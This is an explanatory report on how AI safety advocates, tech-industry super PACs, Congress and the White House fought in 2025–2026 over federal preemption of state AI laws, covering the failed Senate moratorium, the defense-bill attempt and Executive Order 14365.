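# How AI safety advocates fought industry money and federal preemption in US politics, 2025–2026

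## The two sides and the rules they fight over

In 2025 and 2026 the American AI industry and its critics fought over who may regulate AI in the United States. Companies and investors asked Congress and the White House to override the AI laws that states were passing, then set up election committees to help politicians who agreed with them. Their opponents were AI safety advocates, the people and groups who want binding limits or duties on developers of the most capable AI, mainly because they fear severe or catastrophic harm. These systems, usually called "frontier AI", are general-purpose models that only a handful of companies make. Legal restraints on developers can range from a duty to publish a safety plan to an order to halt development, and the state laws on frontier AI are among the milder ones.

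### Why the rules are mostly state rules

Congress has never passed a broad AI law. Members have introduced hundreds of bills mentioning artificial intelligence since 2017, but fewer than 30 had become law by May 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Nearly half of those were provisions inside spending or defense bills.

States moved to fill the gap. Their legislators introduced fewer than 200 AI bills in 2023, over 600 in 2024 and about 1,200 in 2025, according to MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*. Most bills do not become law, but *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Babwah Brennen, 2026) counts 159 state AI laws enacted in 2025 and another 109 by July 1, 2026.

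Most of these laws are also narrow. In *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025) found that 22 states passed laws in 2024 against AI-generated sexual imagery of children or of people who had not consented, and 17 passed laws on AI in political advertising. Only Colorado had enacted a sweeping law with heavy duties for developers. California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill to reduce extreme risks from frontier AI by regulating developers, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. A year later, California and New York enacted milder frontier AI laws, which require safety frameworks and reports of serious incidents.

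Companies call the result a patchwork. Engine, a startup lobby, complains in *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* that a startup with users in a dozen states can face a dozen sets of obligations. The Institute for Family Studies (2026), a conservative family-policy group, answers that the alarming totals count bills rather than laws. By its figures, which come from a different tracker than Babwah Brennen's, states enacted 136 of 1,136 bills in 2025, and only 26 of those directly regulated AI companies. Both can be right, because a small firm selling software to insurers or employers may well face many different rules, while a frontier developer faces very few about how it builds its models.

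### Three ways to override a state

The Constitution makes federal law supreme over state law, so when the two cover the same subject, the federal rule displaces the state one. This is called preemption. Congress can preempt state law expressly, by saying so in a statute, or by implication, as the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2019) explains.

When Congress overrides state rules, it usually replaces them with a federal one. Less than a month after Vermont's labeling requirement for genetically modified food took effect, Barack Obama signed a statute that barred such state rules and set a much weaker federal standard. Fu and Phillips-Robins find a recurring bargain behind such laws between an industry that fears many state rules more than one federal rule and legislators who want some rule to exist. They add that, under Supreme Court precedent, Congress cannot simply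 forbid states to legislate in a field, but must also create a federal scheme that regulates private actors there.

A hypothetical law shows how much depends on the form. Suppose a state requires frontier developers to report any serious safety incident within three days and to pay an outside auditor to inspect their safeguards every year.

A moratorium bans states from making or enforcing AI laws for a set number of years. The statute stays on the books, but nobody can enforce it, so developers may ignore both duties, and no federal duty replaces them. When the ban ends, the state gets its power back. The House proposal of May 2025 was a moratorium. It would have barred states for ten years from enforcing laws that regulate AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, according to Cantwell's *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws*. Frazier and Thierer (2025)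 note in *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* that it also covered cities and counties.

Under full preemption, Congress writes its own rule and makes it exclusive, which permanently displaces the state law unless Congress reverses itself. If the federal rule requires a report within thirty days and no audit, developers can report more slowly than before and no longer need an auditor, but they must report in every state, including those that had required nothing of them. Whether the public gains depends on what the federal rule contains.

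Under floor preemption, the same thirty-day rule is a national minimum. The invented state keeps its three-day deadline and its audit because both are stricter, but the thirty-day rule replaces a neighbor's sixty-day deadline. The Clean Air Act works this way, and *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* (Center for American Progress, 2025) presents it as the right model for AI. A floor does little for a company that objects to the patchwork of state laws, since the company can still have to meet the strictest state's rules.

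Fu and Phillips-Robins think the case for one national rule is strongest for the development of large models, because the market is national and the federal government has expertise on weapons and security that states lack. This is awkward for AI safety advocates, whose favorite state laws cover that development. Some advocates agree, on conditions. Brad Carson, a former congressman who leads the pro-regulation group Public First Action, says in CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) that preemption is natural once Washington has a "comprehensive federal approach." The remaining dispute is over what the federal rule would contain and whether the states lose their laws before it exists.

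### How money enters an election

Hard money is money that donors give directly to a candidate's campaign, and federal law caps it. In 2025–2026, an individual could give a candidate up to $3,500 per election, with the primary and the general election counted separately, according to the Federal Election Commission's guide *Contribution limits*.

A super PAC is a political committee with no such cap. It may take unlimited sums from people, companies and unions and spend them on elections, but it may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. This freedom to raise and spend grew out of the Supreme Court's 2010 ruling in *Citizens United* and a related case. A super PAC usually spends through independent expenditures, which Political Law Briefing (2026) defines as spending on a message that expressly urges the election or defeat of a named candidate.

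A 501(c)(4) is a nonprofit "social welfare" organization, named for the section of the tax code that covers it. It may do campaign work as long as that isn't its primary activity, though the Congressional Research Service's *501(c)(4)s and Campaign Activity* reports many open questions about how to measure this. PBS's *The Rules That Govern 501(c)(4)s* explains that it can generally keep its donors secret unless someone gives specifically for a political ad. Super PACs must name their donors, but when a donor is a nonprofit or another committee, the public may never learn where the money originally came from.

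### The industry's committees

Leading the Future, the largest of the industry's super PAC networks, launched in August 2025, less than two months after the Senate rejected the moratorium. Its main backers were the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenAI, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman with his wife Anna. PYMNTS reported initial commitments of $50 million from Andreessen Horowitz and $50 million from Brockman. The investors Joe Lonsdale and Ron Conway and the AI company Perplexity also backed it, according to SiliconANGLE's *Silicon Valley AI leaders launch $100M Leading the Future super-PAC* (2025). Before the launch, Andreessen Horowitz's head of government affairs held talks with Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, according to The Washington Times' *Leading the Future*.

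By April 2026 the network said it had raised more than $140 million. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* reports that Andreessen Horowitz and its two founders supplied all of the $25 million the lead committee raised in the first quarter of that year. About 7,000 people would each have to give a candidate the legal maximum for one election to match that $25 million.

The money then goes to two arms: Think Big, which backs Democrats, and American Mission, which backs Republicans. Build American AI, a 501(c)(4) that does not have to name its donors, runs issue ads for a federal rule. The watchdog Campaign Legal Center (2026) filed a complaint with the Federal Election Commission alleging that both arms unlawfully hide who receives their payments.

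The network's stated mission is to oppose policies that "stifle innovation" or help China overtake the United States in AI, and the politicians who support them, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*. Josh Vlasto, one of its two leaders, told CNBC that it wants a "broad, national, consistent framework" and denied that it opposes state laws as such. Researcher Molly White says more bluntly in her tracker, Citation Needed, that American Mission chiefly wants federal rules that would override stronger state protections.

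Meta, the owner of Facebook, separately put $65 million into state elections. Friendlier state legislatures are useful to it even if Congress never overrides state AI laws. Meta has four super PACs. Forge the Future Project supports Republicans and Making Our Tomorrow supports Democrats, and spending began in Texas and Illinois, according to The Decoder's *Meta pours $65 million into state elections to back AI-friendly politicians*. The two older committees are the American Technology Excellence Project, which works across several states, and Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across California, according to Urwin's *These Super PACs Are Plotting an AI Regulation Showdown in 2026*.

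Leading the Future took its method from Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC network, where Vlasto had been spokesman. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes the method as building a huge war chest, punishing candidates who want unwelcome regulation, and spending freely on friends and possible friends in both parties. In 2024 Fairshake spent about $10 million against Katie Porter, a California Democrat running for the Senate. Its banners and vans accused her of taking corporate money and did not mention cryptocurrency, according to Washington Examiner's *Crypto giants amass political capital after backing winning primary candidates*. Porter lost the primary. Fairshake also spent roughly $10 million each to support the Democrats Elissa Slotkin and Ruben Gallego, who won their Senate races, according to Protos' *How much Fairshake and its affiliates spent in your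 state*.

The attack is meant to influence other politicians. A legislator who sees Porter lose may decide that a vote on crypto is not worth $10 million of hostile advertising, and the industry then influences that legislator without spending anything against them. Congress later passed a major law on stablecoins, a kind of cryptocurrency, but it is hard to say how much Fairshake contributed. Semafor's *Did crypto get unlikely help becoming a campaign kingmaker?* (2025) found that the pro-Israel lobby AIPAC had put $32 million into 29 of the same races, and some crypto insiders privately wondered whether their industry had built its reputation by following AIPAC's choices. A network that mostly backs likely winners will also have a good record whether or not its money affects the results. The AI committees, by contrast, lost their largest general-election bet in November 2026, as Stan (2026)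 reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*.

### The coalition on the other side

The people who want to keep state AI laws agree on little else. Groups that worry about catastrophe from frontier AI include Encode, which began as a youth movement; the Future of Life Institute, known for its 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful models; and Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), which published a report on preemption while the moratorium was before the Senate. Child-safety groups care about chatbots that talk to minors about sex or self-harm. Unions want to protect jobs and limit what software may decide about workers. Privacy and civil-liberties groups such as the Center for Democracy and Technology also opposed the moratorium. IAPP's *How proposed AI enforcement moratorium cuts into US state-level powers* describes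 how state lawmakers saw it as an attack on their own authority.

Some conservatives also oppose preemption, either because they believe on principle that Washington should leave states alone or because they distrust large technology companies. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee voiced that distrust when she warned that the moratorium would let those companies "exploit kids, creators, and conservatives." The alliance is not secure. Vice President JD Vance has argued for preemption as a way to keep "progressive" states from controlling AI. Schneier on Security's *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI* (2025) interprets his argument as a sign that the issue is turning partisan, even though both parties have good reasons to defend state laws.

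The coalition is broader on chatbots than on frontier AI. By Babwah Brennen's count, fourteen states passed laws on companion chatbots or similar products in the first half of 2026, six under full Democratic control and eight under full Republican control. Only California, New York and Illinois, all Democratic states, have imposed broad safety duties on frontier developers. A federal bill that preempted frontier laws but spared child-safety laws could therefore satisfy much of the coalition and leave the AI safety advocates with nothing.

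Nor does the industry stand wholly on one side. Anthropic, a frontier developer and OpenAI's rival, gave $20 million to Public First Action.

### Four kinds of power

"Industry power" can mean at least four things: the ability to pass a law, block one, shape what it contains, or punish a politician for supporting it. A group may have one of these abilities without the others.

Passing a law is harder than blocking one. A federal preemption statute needs the House, the president's signature and, for most bills, 60 of the Senate's 100 votes, so it needs support from both parties. A single refusal can block a bill, as Newsom's veto of SB 1047 did. The industry therefore has the harder task in Congress, where it wants to pass preemption, while safety advocates have the harder task in the states, where they are the ones trying to pass laws.

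The fight over New York's RAISE Act, a frontier AI safety law, involved both shaping the law and punishing a supporter. Governor Kathy Hochul got legislators to weaken its reporting duties and penalties before it took effect. Leading the Future then supported the law, according to CNBC, but still spent about $8 million against Alex Bores, an assemblyman running for Congress who had pushed for the stronger version.

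The fact that the industry wanted a result is weak evidence that the industry caused it. Hochul may have had other reasons to soften the bill, and candidates lose primaries for many reasons. An official who changed course after the pressure began would be better evidence. The effect of punishing a candidate would show up mainly in how other politicians behave. White told NPR that one junior member of Congress would hardly affect AI regulation, and that the winning side would use its victories to threaten other candidates.

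## The 99–1 Senate vote of July 2025

In May 2025, House Republicans put the ten-year moratorium into the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, President Trump's package of tax breaks and spending cuts. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a conservative-leaning think tank, had proposed the idea in 2024. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, raised it at a hearing in May 2025. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Cruz he could hardly imagine how to comply with 50 different sets of rules, according to Brown and O'Brien (2025) of the Associated Press in *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*.

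The drafters placed the ban in a section about modernizing federal computer systems. States could still have enforced laws that help companies adopt AI, as well as "generally applicable" laws, such as those against fraud, that treat AI like anything else. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Law Preemption Report* (2025) calls these exceptions narrow.

On May 22 the House passed the whole bill by 215 votes to 214, as Sullivan (2025) noted in *A Federal AI Power Move... without a Real Preemption Clause*. Members were voting on the president's main legislation, so the count is poor evidence of support for the moratorium. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, wrote on June 3 that she had not known about the clause and would have voted no if she had. Her switched vote would have defeated the bill.

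### Turning a ban into a budget item

A procedure called reconciliation lets the Senate pass budget bills with a simple majority instead of the usual 60 votes. Republicans held 53 seats, so they could use it to pass a moratorium without Democratic votes.

The Byrd Rule bars provisions from budget reconciliation bills if they are mainly about something other than the budget. The Senate parliamentarian, a nonpartisan adviser on procedure, judges whether a provision complies. A plain ban on state laws neither raises nor spends money. Even Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican who liked the idea, was unsure in May whether the ban could get through the Senate's procedures, according to Fortune (2025).

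Cruz therefore made the ban a condition of federal funding. His June 5 text added $500 million for AI infrastructure to BEAD, the federal program that helps states extend broadband, but only states that paused their AI rules could receive a share, according to Roll Call's *Revamped Senate AI provision faces quick opposition* (2025). Cruz's staff stressed that the program was optional in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support*.

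Whether a state could realistically refuse depended on how much money it would lose. An even split of $500 million would give each state $10 million, which a large state could easily refuse. But BEAD already had $42.45 billion, or about $850 million per state, and few governors would give that up to keep a law on deepfakes. Arnold and Bullock (2025), of the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), concluded that courts would most likely read Cruz's text as covering all of the BEAD money.

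Cruz denied this. The parliamentarian cleared the provision on the weekend of June 21 but reopened her review a few days later. On June 27 she accepted it on the condition that it applied only to the new $500 million, according to a statement by Senate Democrats in Axios' *Senate parliamentarian approves revised state AI pause* (2025). Cruz declared the matter settled, but Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, was still disputing the wording on June 30, after the Senate had begun voting on amendments, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz, Cantwell Still at Odds on AI Moratorium and BEAD Funding* (2025).

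Linking the moratorium to broadband funding solved Cruz's procedural problem but hurt him politically, because it gave senators with no strong view on AI regulation a reason to care about the provision: rural internet. Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025) concluded that the link backfired because opponents could now warn states that they might lose the full $42 billion.

### Who lobbied, and what worried Republicans

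The moratorium was the top priority for Microsoft, Meta and other large technology companies, according to Bloomberg Law's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025). The US Chamber of Commerce and the National Association of Manufacturers endorsed it, as did Club for Growth and Americans for Prosperity, two conservative small-government groups. Trump's AI adviser David Sacks and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick publicly promoted it. Supporters argued that a patchwork of state laws would slow American companies in a race with China.

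Americans for Responsible Innovation lobbied members of Congress against the moratorium, and the Alliance for Secure AI, a Texas nonprofit, prepared ads for conservative viewers of Fox News streaming and Newsmax. The Texas Tribune (2025) reported that the ads would highlight past warnings by conservatives, including Cruz, about superhuman AI "going rogue". Child-safety groups, unions, the conservative Heritage Foundation, and many state attorneys general and legislators also opposed the moratorium. Megan Garcia, a Florida mother who has sued a chatbot maker over her 14-year-old son's suicide, wrote to lawmakers that it would let companies sell dangerous products with impunity.

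Seventeen Republican governors joined them on June 27, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, Trump's former press secretary. They praised the rest of the bill but asked the leaders of both chambers to remove this provision. The examples in their letter (Republican Governors, 2025) are all consumer laws: Arkansas's rules on copyright and on sexual images of real people, and Utah's requirement that companies disclose when a customer is talking to AI. The governors did not mention frontier AI or catastrophic risk. They objected that Congress was taking away a state power without public debate and offering only "as-yet-unwritten regulations" in return.

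The Republican senators who resisted had different reasons:

- Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee wanted to protect children online and Nashville's musicians. Her state's ELVIS Act restricts the use of AI to copy an artist's voice or likeness without consent.
- Josh Hawley of Missouri worried about jobs. He asked The Dispatch, for *GOP Lawmakers Wage Tug-of-War Over AI Regulation*, whether America would have any assistants, accountants or truck drivers left.
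- John Cornyn of Texas, who never promised to vote against the provision, was unsure what it would do to an AI law that his state's governor had just signed.

Rand Paul of Kentucky and Ron Johnson of Wisconsin were also firm opponents. Other Republicans disliked the risk to popular broadband grants.

### A deal that lasted a day

On Sunday, June 29, Blackburn and Cruz announced a compromise. The pause would last five years instead of ten, and it would spare state laws on children's online safety and on a person's name, image and likeness. Blackburn said she was pleased. She had another reason to settle, because she hoped Cruz would then advance her Kids Online Safety Act, according to a Politico report cited in Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?*

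The exemption written for the ELVIS Act would probably not have covered it. At 9:55 that evening LawAI published a short analysis, Arnold and Bullock (2025), *The AI Moratorium*. The new text listed child-safety and likeness laws as examples of generally applicable laws, but exempted such laws only if they did not put an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. The ELVIS Act is aimed almost entirely at AI, and its burden falls almost entirely on AI companies, so that burden is disproportionate on any ordinary reading. Arnold and Bullock also thought companies could enforce the moratorium themselves by suing any state that tried to apply its law to them.

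Supporters read the clause more favorably. R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* treats the new language as a clarification that only added named examples to a list of laws that were already exempt. Even if that reading is right, the clause gave companies wording to dispute in court, and a state would have had to defend its child-safety law there before relying on the exemption.

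On Monday morning the deal still looked safe. Nguyen reconstructed the day for The Verge in *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium*. Mike Davis, a conservative lawyer and activist with access to Trump's circle, called Steve Bannon, a former Trump aide and host of the *War Room* podcast, and told him the compromise was worse than the original. They spent the day urging listeners to call their senators and reject an "AI amnesty", and Bannon spoke to Blackburn directly. Meanwhile, about 140 mostly left-leaning organizations, including Encode and Common Sense Media, signed a letter against the new text.

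By then the Senate was in a "vote-a-rama", the session near the end of reconciliation in which senators may offer unlimited amendments and vote on them one after another. Democrats had made the clerks read the 940-page bill aloud, which took 16 hours.

Around 8 p.m. Blackburn confirmed that she was leaving the deal, less than 24 hours after she made it. About an hour later she and Cantwell filed an amendment to remove the whole provision. Susan Collins of Maine, a moderate Republican, then signed on. Supporters of the moratorium hoped that Trump would publicly defend it and persuade loyal Republicans to vote for it. Cruz later said that Trump had privately called the compromise "a terrific agreement," but the president made no public statement that night.

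After 4 a.m. on July 1, ninety-nine senators, including Cruz, voted to strike the provision. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep it. Reports differ on which text they struck. Communications Daily's *Senate Sends Reconciliation Package Back to House With 800 MHz Pipeline* (2025) describes a five-year freeze, but Brown and O'Brien report that Cruz had withdrawn that compromise, which would mean the Senate struck the ten-year version. The amendment also deleted the $500 million.

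### What the 99 votes measure

With every senator voting, an amendment needs 51 votes, because a tie defeats it unless the vice president votes in favor. If all 47 Democrats voted to remove the moratorium, they needed four Republicans. Before Blackburn made a deal with Cruz, The Texas Tribune named her, Hawley, Paul and Johnson as among the moratorium's most ardent Republican opponents. If no other Republican was ready to defect, the deal left the opponents with 50 votes, one short, until Blackburn switched back.

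Nguyen leaves Johnson out of her count, so in her account Blackburn's return made it 50–50 and Collins provided the deciding vote. On either count, the moratorium was within a vote or two of surviving, and the votes of the other 47 or 48 Republicans, including Cruz, were not needed to strike it.

The senators probably had not changed their minds about state AI laws overnight. Cruz had suggested adopting the amendment by voice vote, which leaves no record of how each senator voted, but Blackburn asked for a recorded vote, according to Axios. *Ted Cruz plan to punish states that regulate AI shot down* cites The Hill's report that Cruz acknowledged many of his colleagues "would prefer not to vote on this matter". A Republican who still supported the moratorium by then would have gained nothing and let a future opponent run an advertisement accusing them of siding with Big Tech against children.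 Neil Chilson, a technology policy analyst who often argues against AI regulation, said the near-unanimous vote was a way to save face. In *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI and usually disagrees with Chilson, accepts that explanation.

Still, the collapse suggests that 52 Republicans thought a losing vote for the industry would hurt them more than a vote against it. The industry had lobbyists that night, but it had no election fund devoted to AI that could reward supporters or punish defectors until Leading the Future launched the next month.

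Even the single vote against the amendment, cast by Tillis, is hard to interpret. Mowshowitz says Tillis was opposing all amendments on principle. *Senators Reject 10-Year Ban on State-Level AI Regulation* (Perrigo and Chow, 2025) cites an unnamed source who said the vote may have been a mistake. But Tillis later defended the moratorium to The Dispatch, saying that a patchwork of state laws would be a huge mistake and that China does not regulate AI province by province. He had just announced his retirement, so an unpopular vote carried little political risk, and the simplest explanation is that he voted against the amendment because he supported the moratorium.

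### Who defeated it

Most accounts of the defeat focus on why Blackburn changed her mind, and many come from people who were trying to change it.

Bannon and Davis claimed the victory, and Republican staffers and conservative technology lobbyists told Nguyen that the two men deserved the credit. Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute agreed, and his account is somewhat more credible because he was crediting people outside his own movement. Blackburn's office denied that Bannon had persuaded her. The campaign was also fairly small. Davis said that 3,000 people made 9,000 contacts with senators' offices, or about 170 for each Republican senator even if they contacted no Democrats. A call from Bannon to a senator who needs conservative voters may well have mattered more.

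Broadband Breakfast's *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025) reports that Davis also says he texted Trump and advised him to stay neutral, despite pressure from Sacks, Lutnick and Cruz. Trump did stay silent, but he had his own reason to, since he wanted the whole bill passed by July 4 and a fight over one clause could delay it.

Populist opposition made it harder for Blackburn to stay in the deal, but the drafting error better explains why she left when she did. What she had been told about the exemption changed between Sunday and Monday, while the length of the pause and the number of laws it would block did not. Advocacy groups took LawAI's analysis to Senate leaders on Monday, according to Transformer, and Blackburn said on the floor that there were "problems with the language". Davis's complaint that the deal was worse than the original was also partly right legally,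 since Arnold and Bullock thought the new burden test might remove protection from some general laws, such as those on data privacy.

The governors' letter cannot have been enough by itself. Sixteen of the seventeen signers came from states with two Republican senators, but of those 32 senators, only Blackburn and Hawley were among the four opponents named by The Texas Tribune. John Thune, the majority leader to whom the governors wrote, represents one of those states. Three days after the letter, the moratorium still seemed to have the votes. But the governors made it easier for Republicans to oppose the moratorium without seeming disloyal to Trump, and Blackburn cited them afterwards in *On AI, Congress Just Provided a Huge Win* (Blackburn, 2025).

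AI safety groups did much of the organizing. Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, says Blackburn might not have changed her mind without Encode, Americans for Responsible Innovation and LawAI, but it calls the result a victory for anti-tech groups and not particularly for AI safety. Mowshowitz, who worries about AI causing human extinction, agrees that hardly anyone publicly mentioned catastrophic risk. Greene came close when she wrote that nobody knows what AI will be capable of in ten years. Most of the public argument was about children, musicians, deepfakes and states' rights.

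Transformer goes further and bets that a moratorium only on laws like California's vetoed SB 1047, which dealt with extreme risks from frontier AI, would have passed. Blackburn's behavior supports this. On Sunday she accepted a text that would have blocked frontier safety laws for five years, and she objected on Monday because it failed to spare the laws she cared about. She also did not oppose preemption itself, saying states should keep their laws until Congress passed "federally preemptive legislation" such as her own children's bill.

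The moratorium might have failed even if Blackburn had stood by her deal. Hawley, Paul and Johnson opposed the moratorium before the deal, and they could have defeated it without her if all three had held firm and Collins had joined them. But Collins signed on only after Blackburn had switched, and many groups in the coalition would have had less reason to fight a ban that truly spared child-safety laws. Cruz's claim that the compromise "would have passed easily" had Blackburn stayed is self-serving but not absurd.

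The industry had come close to winning. Its allies had got a ban on state AI rules through the House without any federal rules to replace them, which Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade* calls unprecedented. They had also satisfied the parliamentarian and won over the leaders of both chambers. They failed once the provision became so well known that supporting it was politically damaging for a few Republicans.

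### What the vote left in place

The Senate kept existing state AI laws in force and left states free to pass more. According to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*, nearly 100 state AI laws survived and nearly 1,000 more had been proposed. Public Citizen, a consumer group, put the number of laws at risk at 200 or more because it also counted other rules on automation, such as those for self-driving cars.

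On July 1, AI safety advocates preserved the chance to pass state frontier safety laws. No state yet had such a law in force for the moratorium to block, and the Senate vote imposed no new duties on developers, such as publishing safety plans, reporting incidents or admitting auditors.

The House accepted the amended bill on July 3, and Trump signed it the next day. But the Senate had not ruled out returning to preemption. Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, said he was still working toward it, according to Inside Privacy. Cruz told reporters that the moratorium would "absolutely" come back.

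## The defense bill and the executive order

Cruz was right that the moratorium would come back. Later in July 2025, the White House published an AI Action Plan that proposed withholding broadband money from states with "burdensome" AI laws. In November, House Republican leaders tried again to pass a ban.

### A second attempt in Congress

On November 17, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise of Louisiana told Punchbowl News that party leaders were seeking support for a ban on enforcing state AI laws, as Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. They wanted to add the ban to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill. Members often attach unrelated measures to that bill because it is almost certain to become law. Most successful federal lawmaking on AI since late 2022 has been done through it, according to Kraus's *Latest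 NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* (2026).

Adding preemption to the defense bill would also have avoided a separate vote like the one in July. The House and Senate had each passed a version without preemption, and their Armed Services committees were merging the two. If the negotiators had added the ban, members would have had to accept it or vote against the whole bill. In *Last-Minute AI Law Preemption May Sneak into the NDAA*, MacKenzie complained that Scalise had released no text, so nobody outside the talks knew how long the ban would last or which laws it would cover.

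This time Trump spoke up, as the moratorium's supporters had hoped he would in July. On November 18 he called for "one Federal Standard instead of a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes" and warned that China would otherwise catch up. He told Congress to put the standard in the defense bill or pass it separately. Sacks backed the technology companies lobbying for the provision, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025). PYMNTS's *State AI Moratorium Dropped From Defense Authorization Bill* (2025) described the White House pressure as intense.

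Much of the July coalition fought the ban again. More than 290 state lawmakers wrote to Congress, and faith leaders, whistleblowers and unions sent their own letters, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI). Hawley called the ban "a terrible provision". Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, called it "a poison pill", meaning that it could turn the defense bill's supporters against the bill. Thune, the Senate Republican leader, said only that the idea was "controversial" and that both sides were "dug in", according to BABL AI's *Scalise Says GOP Searching for New Path to Advance AI Preemption*.

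On December 2, Scalise told reporters that the defense bill "wasn't the best place" for preemption and that leaders were looking for another. The final text, released the following Sunday, did not include preemption.

Republican leaders never gave a fuller public explanation. Carson, the president of ARI and head of Public First Action, credited a popular movement against the ban, but he had an interest in saying so. The Senate's rules may be a better explanation. The July budget bill needed only a simple majority, but the defense bill needed 60 votes, including at least seven from the Democratic side. Scalise could have tried to win Democrats over with a federal safety standard, but he never published one. Without it, Republican leaders would have risked the defense bill for a provision that some of their own members disliked.

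### What Trump ordered

A draft executive order on state AI laws had leaked in November. Republican leaders reportedly asked Trump to hold it back while they tried the defense bill, according to a news story on the blog Spiegelstuff (2025). Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, with Cruz, Lutnick and Sacks beside him. In *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), he gave these instructions:

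- The attorney general had 30 days to create an AI Litigation Task Force whose "sole responsibility" would be to challenge state AI laws.
- The Commerce Department had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws. It had to include laws that make AI models alter "truthful outputs" and laws that might force companies to disclose information in violation of the Constitution.
- Commerce also had 90 days to make states with laws on that list ineligible for BEAD's "non-deployment" money, which is what remains after a state has paid for building its broadband networks.
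- Every federal agency had to check whether it could deny other discretionary grants to states with conflicting AI laws, unless those states agreed not to enforce them while they received the money.
- The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. Its 90 days would start only when Commerce published the list.
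- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, had 90 days to explain when federal law against deception overrides state laws on what AI models produce.
- Sacks and the president's science adviser had to draft a preemption law for Congress.

The order's exemptions apply only to the last item, the proposal to Congress, which could not override state laws on child safety, most aspects of data centers or state governments' own use of AI. Bullock (2025) points out in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order* that the task force could still sue over a child-safety law, or an agency withhold a grant because of it. The White House said it would not target laws that protect children and consumers or prevent fraud, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), but the order's clauses on lawsuits and funding do not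 include that promise.

AI safety advocates had won a small concession in the final order. The leaked draft attacked SB 53, California's 2025 frontier AI law, and mocked the "purely speculative suspicion" that AI might pose a catastrophic risk. The version Trump signed named only a Colorado law against "algorithmic discrimination", or unlawful bias in automated decisions about matters such as jobs and loans. Bullock thought this lowered the chance of a federal attack on SB 53 from "virtually certain" to "merely probable". The order's instructions on disclosure still threatened SB 53, because that law mainly requires developers to disclose information.

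### Why an order cannot cancel a state law

An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal officials. Congress can preempt state law or give an agency the power to do so by regulation, but the president generally cannot do it alone, and Trump did not claim to in his order. Companies therefore still had to obey state AI laws unless a court blocked them, as the law firm Baker Botts advised its clients.

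None of the order's threats had legal force on its own. The task force had to persuade a judge. The order suggested arguing that state AI laws unconstitutionally burden trade between states, an argument Andreessen Horowitz had made in September 2025. But in 2023 the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, even though the ban mostly affected farmers in other states. The majority said that state laws generally violate the constitutional limit on burdening interstate trade only when they deliberately favor in-state businesses over outsiders. The state laws on frontier AI do not favor in-state businesses in this way.

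Under an older test, from a 1970 case about Arizona cantaloupes, a court may strike down even a neutral law if its burden on trade is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. Andreessen Horowitz argued that laws like New York's RAISE Act would do little for safety. Bullock replies that legislators are supposed to make that judgment, and he doubts a federal court would overrule them.

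The FCC had an even weaker basis for acting, because Congress gave it power over telecommunications, and AI is not a telecommunications service. Lawrence Spiwak, a lawyer who strongly supports preemption, called the attempt "a Quixotic exercise in futility".

Bullock took the funding threat most seriously, because the government can withhold money without first winning a lawsuit. The leftover broadband money from the BEAD program came to more than $21 billion. States could argue that Congress divided BEAD funds by a formula and never made them depend on AI policy. They could also cite a November 2025 ruling by a federal court in Rhode Island that the Transportation Department could not make states help enforce immigration law as a condition of their grants. But the statute behind BEAD heavily favors the government in court, and in most cases a state would have to show corruption, fraud or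 misconduct. Even a state that eventually won might wait years for its money.

The threat to withhold broadband grants was also poorly suited to stopping frontier AI laws. Small rural states need the grants most, while California and New York can better afford to lose them and keep their laws.

### How much of it happened

The Justice Department created its task force on January 9, 2026, a day early. The other agencies missed all three of their March 11 deadlines, according to Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026). Commerce still had not published its list of onerous laws on June 22, the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) found. Until it did, the FCC's deadline could not start to run and no state law was officially classed as onerous.

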